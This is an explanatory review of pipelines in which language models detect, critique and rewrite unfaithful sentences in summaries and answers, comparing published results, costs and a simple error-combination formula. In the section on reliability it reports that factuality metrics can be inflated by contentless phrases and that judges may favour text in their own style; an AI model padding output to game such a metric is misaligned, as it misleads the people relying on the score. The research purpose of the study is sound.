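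This test had no detector and hardly needed one, because the prompts were chosen to produce bad answers. Both versions instructed the model to remove harmful content and gave it no option to copy the answer unchanged. The closest comparison in the work of Wadhwa and colleagues is therefore between detect-then-refine and the three-step pipeline, since in both the refiner is always told that the response has been flagged. On TofuEval, adding the critique increased the rating gain by 0.14 with Llama 3 and by 0.06 with GPT-4, which fits the earlier finding that critiques help weaker models more. Llama 2 fits that finding only on AlignScore and wins, because the critique reduced its rating gain by 0.07.

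### How reliable the comparisons are

No human raters compared the four pipelines in either paper. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the gap between automatic and human judgements, but considered crowdworkers too expensive and unreliable. The results therefore depend on automatic measures, some of which use the same model as the pipeline they evaluate.

Wadhwa and colleagues have this problem with MiniCheck, which they use as both detector and judge. The next table shows the increase in the MiniCheck score, in percentage points.

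| Pipeline | TofuEval, Llama 2 | TofuEval, Llama 3 | TofuEval, GPT-4 | UltraChat, Llama 2 | UltraChat, Llama 3 | UltraChat, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect-then-refine | +8.2 | +7.5 | +17.2 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +5.5 |
| Three-step | +19.1 | +22.1 | +19.9 | +21.3 | +23.9 | +22.8 |

All six differences between the pipelines are significant, but the measure favours the three-step pipeline. Its critic reviews exactly the sentences that MiniCheck rejected, and the refiner changes them. In detect-then-refine, the refiner has to identify those sentences itself. A long UltraChat response fails if MiniCheck rejects even one sentence, so fixing an error in a different sentence does not make it pass.

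False alarms can also increase the score. If MiniCheck rejects a correct sentence, such as the one about the library's three-week closure, and the refiner deletes it, MiniCheck may then accept the summary even though the reader has lost a correct fact.

The three-step pipeline's advantage on UltraChat with GPT-4 is probably real but smaller than the gap between 22.8 and 5.5 suggests. AlignScore also favours the three-step pipeline (0.07 against 0.04), but the 1-to-5 rating favours detect-then-refine (0.27 against 0.21). AlignScore is not entirely independent evidence, because it works much like MiniCheck.

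Wan and colleagues avoid this overlap by using GPT-4o and Claude as detectors and MiniCheck only for scoring. But on their MeetingBank sample, MiniCheck was about ten points less accurate than the best detector. MiniCheck may therefore miss some of the errors that the pipeline corrects, which would make the detector look less useful than it is.

The measured gain from a repair can depend heavily on which model judges it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), Qwen2.5-32B selected unsupported claims in 916 flagged answers based on retrieved documents, and another model rewrote those claims. The share of answers judged to contain an error fell by 28.4 percentage points with the same Qwen model as judge, 20.9 with Llama 3.1 70B and 1.5 with Gemma 2 27B. Gemma judged about 99% of the original answers to contain errors,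 and nearly as many of the repaired ones, so its judgments could show little improvement. But all three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order, which suggests that rankings are more reliable than the size of a gain.

These scores also don't show unnecessary edits. Mulakkayala and colleagues found that the pipeline edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

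Wadhwa and colleagues also used GPT-4 both to teach the Llama models and to judge every rewrite. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies how a judge can favour models trained on its own output. All four Llama pipelines learned from GPT-4, but some mostly copied the original response. Any such bias would most help the three-step pipeline, which inserted the most new text in GPT-4's style. When GPT-4 was the refiner, it rated its own writing.

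The ratings are also too coarse to distinguish the best pipelines. With GPT-4 on TofuEval, the final rating was 4.94 for detect-then-refine, 4.95 for critique-then-refine and 4.97 for the three-step pipeline, all close to the maximum of 5. Yet MiniCheck rejected roughly 30% of the summaries from the three-step pipeline. MiniCheck's false alarms probably account for some of this gap, and lenient ratings from GPT-4 may account for the rest.

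GPT-4 rated the original responses again for every pipeline, so differences between these ratings roughly show the random variation. The average for the same TofuEval summaries ranged from 4.44 to 4.49, and for the UltraChat responses from 4.46 to 4.54. A difference of a few hundredths between two pipelines therefore means little. On UltraChat with GPT-4, critique-then-refine had a larger gain than detect-then-refine (0.28 versus 0.27) but a lower final rating (4.79 versus 4.81).

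Small test sets add to the uncertainty. The four-point difference in wins between GPT-4's critique-then-refine and three-step pipelines on TofuEval comes from about 11 summaries. The 0.7-point differences in Wan and colleagues' results are equivalent to about two sentences in each half of TofuEval. On MediaSum, their best three-step pipeline scored significantly higher on MiniCheck than the original summaries, but not than direct refinement. On UltraChat, even its 3.9-point gain over the originals was not significant.

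Superficial wording may also affect the scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that automatic metrics respond to superficial cues. It then tested whether metrics, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, could be manipulated by adding phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses". A refiner that adds such phrases might score higher without correcting anything.

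### What newer models might change

GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and the versions of GPT-4o and Claude that Wan and colleagues used date from 2024. No one appears to have published a rerun of the four pipelines with 2026 models. Some newer studies compare rewriting with and without feedback, but on different tasks.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. It scored each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. When models tried to improve their answers without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When they received the checklist items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7.

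This suggests that a good critique still helped models much stronger than GPT-4. But the result exaggerates what a real critic could achieve, because the feedback came from the same checklist as the score. The task also differs from correcting a summary, where the model can compare the summary with its source document. Finding an error there without help should be easier than finding a flaw in a legal essay.

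Feedback also helped in two other studies. *HalluScope* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about images. A general instruction to correct the answer raised accuracy from 68.8% to 76.8%, marking the wrong words raised it to 77.6%, and naming the type of error as well raised it to 79.4%. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found that even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters was better than none, though their summarisation test measured coverage instead of faithfulness.

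### How many model calls each pipeline needs

A pipeline's cost depends mainly on how often it calls a large model, since MiniCheck takes little compute. The table gives the estimated number of calls for 100 TofuEval summaries of 2.7 sentences each. The estimates assume that MiniCheck flags half of the summaries and 76 of the 270 sentences, which follows from its precision and recall on this set. The last column repeats the rating gain with GPT-4.

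| Pipeline | MiniCheck calls | Critic calls | Refiner calls | Large-model calls | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | +0.22 |
| Detect-then-refine | 270 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +0.47 |
| Critique-then-refine | 0 | 270 | 100 | 370 | +0.49 |
| Three-step | 270 | 76 | 50 | 126 | +0.53 |

Detect-then-refine uses the fewest large-model calls and improves the rating more than twice as much as direct refinement. With GPT-4, there is little reason to use direct refinement if a small detector is available. The three-step pipeline needs about two and a half times as many large-model calls as detect-then-refine, and its rating gain is 0.06 larger, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama 3, the three-step pipeline is significantly better than detect-then-refine.

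Critique-then-refine needs nearly three times as many large-model calls as the three-step pipeline. Each of these calls includes the source document, which averages 778 words in this test set. For 100 summaries, critique-then-refine processes about 288,000 words of source text and the three-step pipeline about 98,000.

The difference is larger for long responses. An UltraChat response of 227 words has about 12 sentences if its sentences are as long as TofuEval's. Critique-then-refine would need about 1,300 calls for 100 such responses. The three-step pipeline would refine about 75 of them and need only 300 large-model calls, even with three flagged sentences in each.

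Using a large model as the detector removes this advantage. If it checks one sentence at a time, as Wan and colleagues do, the three-step pipeline needs 396 large-model calls for the 100 TofuEval summaries, slightly more than critique-then-refine. The detector's answers are shorter than full critiques, so the two pipelines may still use similar amounts of compute. Labelling every sentence of a summary in one call would reduce the total to 226. A critic could also review a whole summary at once, which would reduce critique-then-refine to 200 calls, but neither paper tested this version.

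## Which step limits the result

An unfaithful sentence can end up in the final text because the detector missed it, the critic and refiner failed to repair it, or the refiner made a faithful sentence unfaithful. A short formula adds up these errors and helps show which step is worth improving.

### How the errors combine

The formula uses the starting share of errors and four rates:

- p is the share of sentences that are unfaithful at the start.
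- s is the detector's hit rate, the share of unfaithful sentences it flags.
- f is the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of faithful sentences it flags.
- g is the repair rate, the share of flagged unfaithful sentences that the critic and refiner make faithful.
- d is the damage rate, the share of flagged faithful sentences that they make unfaithful.

An unfaithful sentence becomes faithful only if the detector flags it and the repair works, which has a probability of s × g. A faithful sentence becomes unfaithful only if the detector flags it and the rewrite damages it, which has a probability of f × d. The unfaithful share after correction is therefore

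p_new = p(1 − sg) + (1 − p)fd.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful (p = 0.2), and that the detector flags 70% of the unfaithful sentences (s = 0.7) and 10% of the faithful ones (f = 0.1). Suppose also that 90% of the critiques are right and the refiner carries out 90% of those, which gives a repair rate of 81% (g = 0.81). The detector flags 140 of the unfaithful sentences and the pipeline repairs about 113 of them, so about 87 of the original errors remain. The detector also flags 80 faithful sentences. If the refiner damages 10% of these (d = 0.1), it adds 8 errors, and the final text has about 95 unfaithful sentences.

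Without a detector, every sentence goes to the critic, so s and f both equal 1. The pipeline then repairs 162 of the 200 errors but damages 80 faithful sentences, which leaves 118 unfaithful ones. The table also gives results for a refiner that damages only 2% of the faithful sentences it receives.

| Damage rate | Detector | Original errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 86.6 | 8.0 | 94.6 |
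| 10% | No | 38.0 | 80.0 | 118.0 |
| 2% | Yes | 86.6 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
| 2% | No | 38.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 |

With the careful refiner, the detector makes the result worse, because it withholds 60 errors from a refiner that could have repaired most of them. The two pipelines leave the same number of errors when the damage rate is

d* = pg(1 − s) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)],

which is about 7% here. The numerator is the share of sentences that would have been repaired if the detector had not missed them. The denominator is the share of faithful sentences that the detector keeps away from the refiner.

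All these numbers are illustrative, and the break-even point depends heavily on how common errors are. With the same detector and repair rate, it moves as follows:

| Unfaithful at the start | Damage rate above which the detector helps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 27.0% |

A detector is worth using when errors are rare and rewriting often damages good text. If half the sentences are wrong, even an unreliable refiner does more good than harm when given every sentence.

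MiniCheck's results on the MediaSum summaries give a more realistic case. About 24% of the summary sentences were unfaithful, and MiniCheck flagged 64% of those and roughly 17% of the faithful ones. With a repair rate of 0.81, the break-even damage rate is about 11%. If GPT-4 damaged a smaller share of faithful sentences than that, filtering with MiniCheck left more errors unrepaired than it prevented, which would fit the small and mixed effect of adding a detector to GPT-4's critiques.

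The formula gives every flagged error the same chance of repair, but obvious errors are probably easier both to detect and to fix. The errors a detector misses may be harder than average, so the totals without a detector are probably too optimistic.

It also assumes that g and d are the same with and without a detector. In practice, a critic that reviews every sentence can write "no error", which lowers both rates. With the fine-tuned Llama critics, both rates would be close to zero and nearly all 200 errors would remain.

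The formula assumes that the refiner leaves unflagged sentences alone. It also measures only faithfulness, so it leaves out the harm of deleting or needlessly rewording a faithful sentence.

### Why good text is harder to improve

Correction reduces the number of errors only if the repairs outnumber the damaged sentences. Without a detector, this requires the share of sentences that are already faithful to be below

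g / (g + d).

If rewriting fixes 81% of unfaithful outputs (g = 0.81) and damages 10% of faithful ones (d = 0.1), rewriting everything makes the text less faithful on average once more than 89% of outputs are already faithful. If only the outputs flagged by a detector are rewritten, this limit becomes sg / (sg + fd), where s is the share of unfaithful outputs it flags and f is the share of faithful outputs it flags by mistake. The limit is then 98% in the example, so a detector that misses 30% of errors can still keep correction from reducing average faithfulness when the text is already very good.

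Several papers apply the same reasoning to whole answers instead of sentences. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives a formula with all four rates for models that revise an answer when their confidence in it is low. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that even a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery when initial accuracy is high.

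*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured the limit by challenging models on their answers to multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, had a break-even accuracy of 74.2% and an actual accuracy of 76.6%. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, although the margin of error includes zero. Qwen3-4B had a break-even accuracy of 93.2% and an actual accuracy of 85.9%, so it had room to gain. Confidence was an imperfect guide to which answers to protect, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

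Repair and damage rates vary greatly between tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise their own answers without outside feedback. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right (the repair rate) and the share of right answers that became wrong (the damage rate), calculated from their published counts. The logic task was to find values that make a formula true. The reasoning questions come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, both in multiple-choice form.

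| Model | Logic, repaired | Logic, damaged | Reasoning, repaired | Reasoning, damaged | Expert, repaired | Expert, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 52% |

In the logic task, where a model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula, it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, which can't be checked this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it started with so few right answers, some of which were probably lucky guesses. At the same rates, a set of answers that started 90% correct would end up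 22% correct.

Correcting a summary probably falls between these extremes. The refiner can check a sentence against the source document, but this requires reading and judgement rather than substitution. Stav and colleagues did not test summaries.

### Supplying one step perfectly

By the same formula, a perfect detector (s = 1, f = 0) would leave p(1 − g) of the sentences unfaithful, and a perfect critic and refiner (g = 1, d = 0) would leave p(1 − s). In the example, these are 38 and 60 sentences out of 1,000, so perfecting the detector would help more. This holds whenever the detector's hit rate is lower than the repair rate.

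Researchers can estimate which rate is lower by supplying one step's correct output and measuring how well the rest works. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. Google's PaLM 2 solved problems step by step in five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swapped them. People marked the first wrong step in most solutions, and a program marked it in the rest.

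Even the best model at finding these errors, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported that there was no error, in only 53% of cases. To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location. The model discarded the wrong step, sampled up to eight alternatives, stopping when one differed from the original, and continued from there. In a control, it did the same from a randomly chosen location.

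| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers lost, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

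Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding errors is the main bottleneck. In every task, revising at the true error location fixed more wrong answers than revising at a random one. Some right answers were lost even with the true location, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

The table supports a weaker claim. Even when PaLM 2 was given the exact location of the error, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so correction was also a serious limit. But the method was deliberately simple and gave PaLM 2 no explanation of the error. A critique might have helped it more.

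Tyen and colleagues' results also show how starting accuracy matters. At their rates for tracking objects, a model that began at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that began at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%, but this is a rough figure because the 6.7% loss represents three of the task's 45 right answers.

In simulations, the error locator only had to be about 60% to 70% accurate for the share of wrong answers fixed to exceed the share of right answers lost in most tasks. A small classifier trained on the other tasks found errors more accurately than the much larger PaLM 2 in four of the five tasks, but the classifier's accuracy ranged from only 6% to 38%.

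RefineBench is a newer test with stronger models. Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist for each problem without telling them which items their answer had failed. The table compares this with giving no feedback and with listing the failed items. The score is the percentage of answers that satisfied every item after five turns.

| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
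|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| The full checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| The failed items | 94.7 | 69.7 |

The checklist raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 44.5 points and Llama's by 43.6, so both models could evidently improve their answers once they knew what to look for. Telling the models which items they had failed added another 19 to 22 points. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the failed items, models fixed most of these but struggled with the rest.

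Besides helping a model detect its errors, the checklist may give away part of the solution, because Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from a reference answer. Detection was also not the only limit for the smallest models, since a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still scored only 22.7 when given the failed items.

### Why there is no single bottleneck

In other experiments, correction fails even when detection is perfect. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), models answered 709 four-option multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning and were then told whether each answer was right, but not which option was correct. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors.

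DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, a little better than guessing. GPT-4o fixed 33.4%. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed only about 17%. Tao and colleagues suggest that telling a model only that its answer is incorrect is often not enough to make it give up a wrong answer it is confident in.

The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models. The formula reproduces Mistral Large's rise from 75.0% to 77.6%. Fixing 17.1% of its wrong answers added 4.3 points, and losing 2.2% of its right answers took away 1.7.

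Even without help, detection was not the main problem on these questions. When the models reviewed their own answers, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy barely moved. When they predicted the star ratings of film reviews, however, they changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, and all five models became less accurate. Part of this harm came from instructing the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. Instructing them to make changes only where there was a specific error reduced the harm but did not remove it.

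Newer models did no better at revising their multiple-choice answers unaided. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. Human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the same task, so answers could be improved without outside information.

Even with perfect error detection, the repair rate also depends on the type of question. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested Llama models that were told when an answer was wrong but not where the error was. With the better of the paper's two correction methods, the 8B model fixed about 82% of its errors on common-sense questions but only 18% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The common-sense questions were easier to correct partly because they were multiple-choice, so learning that an answer was wrong ruled out one option.

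In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder problems in a set of grade-school math questions. The last column shows the results when the model first tried to locate its error and then used that location as a hint.

| Model | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Errors corrected with own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
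| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. This was possible because separate prompts tested detection and correction, and a model that solves a problem again may get it right without recognising the first mistake. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected about a quarter.

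The hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude worse. Li states that they hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 corrections to 8, although with only 30 errors that gain could easily be chance. PaLM 2 had improved when given the true error locations, so the most likely problem is that these models often picked the wrong step. A critic that marks the wrong error span with high confidence could mislead a refiner in the same way.

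Li also suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, while a larger share of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. This evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors. If the pattern is real, then as the model writing the responses improves, the repair rate falls and more correct answers are at risk.

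Critique can also limit the result. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning questions. Each model was given its own wrong solution and the right answer, and wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4%.

Many of the hints were too general, illogical or empty, and longer ones tended to produce smaller gains. But the same small model wrote and used the hints, so some of the failure may have come from how it used them on the second attempt. The gain is also an average over all questions, including those the model had already answered correctly, so it understates the share of errors the hints fixed.

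### Which step needs the larger model

Yang and colleagues used a pipeline with a generator to write the first draft, a critic and a refiner, but no detector. They varied the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. They tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion.

The table gives the gap between the best and worst results as each model's size varied. The first four tasks use percentage scores. The last uses a rating of how well a new sentence fits a story, so its numbers are on a different scale.

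| Task | Qwen3 generator | Qwen3 critic | Qwen3 refiner | Gemma 3 generator | Gemma 3 critic | Gemma 3 refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Completing stories | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

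Critic size mattered least in every row. With Qwen3, refiner size always mattered most, but with Gemma 3, generator size mattered more than refiner size in three of the five tasks.

Yang and colleagues rated samples of critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's were not misleading. The main difference was that the large critic found more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged that a meeting with Ronald was 15 minutes too short, but only the large critic flagged that Nancy was unavailable at the time of another meeting. The refiner did not always use the extra comments.

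Even the 0.6B critic raised results on the four tasks scored as percentages by 4.6 to 11.1 points, and the story rating by 3.7 to 4.0, compared with a refiner that received no critique. Because this baseline is a rewrite rather than the first draft, part of the benefit may come from preventing harmful changes.

A small refiner could undo the benefit. With Qwen3-32B as generator and critic, the refined result was worse than the first draft in 12 of 30 combinations of task and refiner size. The same happened in 9 of 30 combinations with Qwen3-14B in those roles, 8 of 30 with Qwen3-8B and 8 of 20 with Gemma 3 27B.

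Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other 9, the refiner followed a misleading critique. Given the same critiques, the 32B refiner generally made only the edits that the good ones required and ignored the misleading ones. In the formula, a larger refiner raises the repair rate and lowers the damage rate, while a larger critic mostly affects the repair rate.

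This suggests using a larger model for the refiner than for the critic, but none of the five tasks measures faithfulness. The summarisation task rewards coverage, so a refiner could raise its score by adding material. Correcting unfaithful sentences usually requires much smaller edits, which may be easier for a small refiner. A small critic may also be enough, but only if it looks for unsupported claims instead of commenting on general quality.

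### When critique makes things worse

A critic that reviews everything can also do harm by objecting to work that was already good. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that plans a data-processing task, critiques and revises the plan, then writes and runs the code. Khurana tested it with DeepSeek-3.2 on 100 simple database queries, switching off the critique, the later repair of failed code, or both.

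| Critique of the plan | Repair of failed code | Queries answered correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 357 seconds |
| No | Yes | 68% | 133 seconds |
| Yes | No | 59% | 50 seconds |
| No | No | 64% | 25 seconds |

Removing the critique raised accuracy by 7 points with code repair and by 5 points without code repair. The critic had flagged unlikely problems, such as a filter returning no rows, and the resulting changes introduced errors into plans that would have worked. The critique lowered accuracy most on queries that compared or ranked records.

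The drop in accuracy with critique is probably not just noise. Three runs of the full system scored 60%, 60% and 64%, all below the 68% without critique, but the 68% comes from a single run and the standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points. The system also critiqued a plan, before there was any output to check, so the result doesn't transfer directly to correcting finished text.

It does fit the formula's prediction for easy material, where few plans have errors to repair and the many correct ones can be damaged. Khurana proposes skipping the critique for simple queries and keeping it for complex tasks with several stages. This rule would work like a detector, but it would judge the task's difficulty instead of looking for errors in the answer.

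## Using several models and several rounds

Several models can work on the same step and compare their answers, and a finished rewrite can go through the whole pipeline again. Both options multiply the number of model calls, so they are worth using only if they improve the output more than a simpler use of the same calls would.

### How models debate

In Wan and colleagues' procedure, two different models or two copies of the same model first answer independently. In each later round, each model receives the other's latest answer and reasoning and answers again. The debate ends when the answers match or after ten rounds.

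Suppose GPT-4o and Claude check the sentence "The library will close on 2 June" against the council minutes. GPT-4o labels it unfaithful because the library reopens on that date. Claude labels it faithful because the date appears in the minutes. In the next round, Claude receives GPT-4o's reason, checks it against the minutes and changes its label to unfaithful. The labels now match, so the debate ends.

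Detection suits this procedure because there are only two possible answers. Two critiques of the same error rarely have the same wording, so a program cannot easily check whether the models agree. Wan and colleagues tried two solutions. In the first, each model reads the other's text and rewrites its own. This leaves two final texts, and the paper reports their average score. In the second, each model writes one candidate, and both models then choose the better one by number. A program can easily compare and count the numbers to determine when to stop, and the process ends with a single text. Choosing also takes less computation, because the models debate only when they pick different candidates.

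### Which steps gained

The table compares the two methods to a single model working alone. The critique columns show error match for the sentences the detector flagged. The refiner columns show the average MiniCheck score on the two halves of TofuEval, where the original summaries scored 78.3.

| Models | Critique, alone | Critique, choosing | Critique, rewriting | Refiner, alone | Refiner, choosing | Refiner, rewriting |
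|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two copies | 67.1 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two copies | 68.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | – | 68.9 | 66.1 | – | 83.4 | 81.4 |

Choosing between critiques worked better than rewriting them for every pair of models. When two copies of GPT-4o rewrote their critiques, the share of critiques that reported no error rose from 29.9% to 35.0%. Reading another critique apparently led the model to withdraw some correct objections.

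Adding refiners improved the results very little. Choosing between two GPT-4o rewrites added 0.3 points. Repeated rewriting by Claude removed 3.7 of the 4.5 points that a single Claude rewrite had gained. With two copies of GPT-4o, rewriting scored slightly higher than choosing, but the difference was not significant and rewriting took more calls.

Using two different models helped most when the task was to choose an answer. It raised detection accuracy, and it also helped in a separate test where the models had to pick the one faithful summary from a set of otherwise unfaithful ones. When that test offered the fewest alternatives, accuracy on MediaSum was 73.1% for GPT-4o alone, 84.6% for Claude alone and 92.3% for the pair, but two copies of Claude also scored 92.3%. Scores of 84.6% and 92.3% match 11 and 12 right answers out of 13, so the pair's lead over Claude alone may be a single summary.

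### The final recipe

The final recipe uses GPT-4o and Claude as the detector, two copies of Claude as the critic and two copies of GPT-4o as the refiner. The critics and refiners choose between candidates. Two copies of GPT-4o scored slightly higher on error match as critics, but Claude's critiques led to better rewrites. With the same refiners, the average MiniCheck score was 84.9 with Claude's critiques and 83.5 with GPT-4o's. The choice of critic therefore mattered more than adding a second refiner.

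On summaries, the recipe scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than a three-step pipeline that used one GPT-4o per step. Wan and colleagues also tested it on 100 long answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Each answer came with supporting passages, which served as the source document.

| Pipeline | MiniCheck score | Rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.7 | 3.5 |
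| One GPT-4o per step | 80.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude detects and critiques, GPT-4o refines | 80.9 | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o per step | 79.1 | 3.9 |
| Final recipe | 82.0 | 4.1 |

The recipe gained 5.3 points, while a single GPT-4o per step gained 3.4. Adding a second copy of GPT-4o to every step lowered the score. When the models had to rely on their own knowledge instead of supporting passages, the recipe scored 70.2 on VeriScore, a measure that checks individual claims, compared with 71.9 for one GPT-4o per step and 62.8 for the original answers.

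The recipe takes many more model calls than using one large model per step, which takes about 396 calls to check 100 TofuEval summaries, by the earlier estimate for the four pipelines. If the recipe flags the same sentences, detection alone takes about 590 calls. Two candidates and two choices for each critique and each rewrite add at least 500 more, for a total of about 1,100.

### Why more rounds and more models add little

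In Wan and colleagues' detection debates, the two models gave the same label from the start for 751 of 813 sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 76.2%. One more round brought agreement on another 50, but balanced accuracy on these was 52.7%, close to chance. The last 12 sentences took two to four extra rounds, and the models did no better on them than guessing. Wan and colleagues suggest that neither model had the knowledge to label these sentences correctly, so neither could give the other a sound argument. The 62 disputed sentences would be good candidates for human review.

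The larger limit is the 751 sentences on which both models agreed from the start, because they often agreed on the wrong label. The models debate only when they disagree, so extra rounds cannot correct the mistakes they share.

A third model helped only when the pipeline was not already tuned. Wan and colleagues added Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed about as well as the other two models. When every model took part in every step, adding Gemini raised the average MiniCheck score from 83.5 to 84.2. The two-model recipe scored higher, at 84.9, and adding Gemini to its detector lowered the score to 84.7.

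Pairing GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B lowered its balanced accuracy on MediaSum from 72.1% to 71.1%. Llama scored 62.2% alone. When the two models disagreed, Llama switched to GPT-4o's answer about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer from Llama.

### Debate compared with a vote

A debate also produces more answers than a single call, and more answers can improve accuracy without any discussion. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should therefore compare debate with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. In their test of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. With nine answers per problem, a three-model debate reached 83.0% and a majority vote reached 88.2%.

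Newer models give a similar result. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Each debate used three copies of one model over three rounds, and each vote used nine independent answers.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
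| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer, but it only matched the vote on the first two tests and lost to it on the third. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models had to reread each other's answers. Mixing different models did not change the result. Across 80 mixed teams, debate scored 1.04 points below a vote among the same models.

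In the debates, 7.6% of all the models' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2% in ten mixed teams. Accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round.

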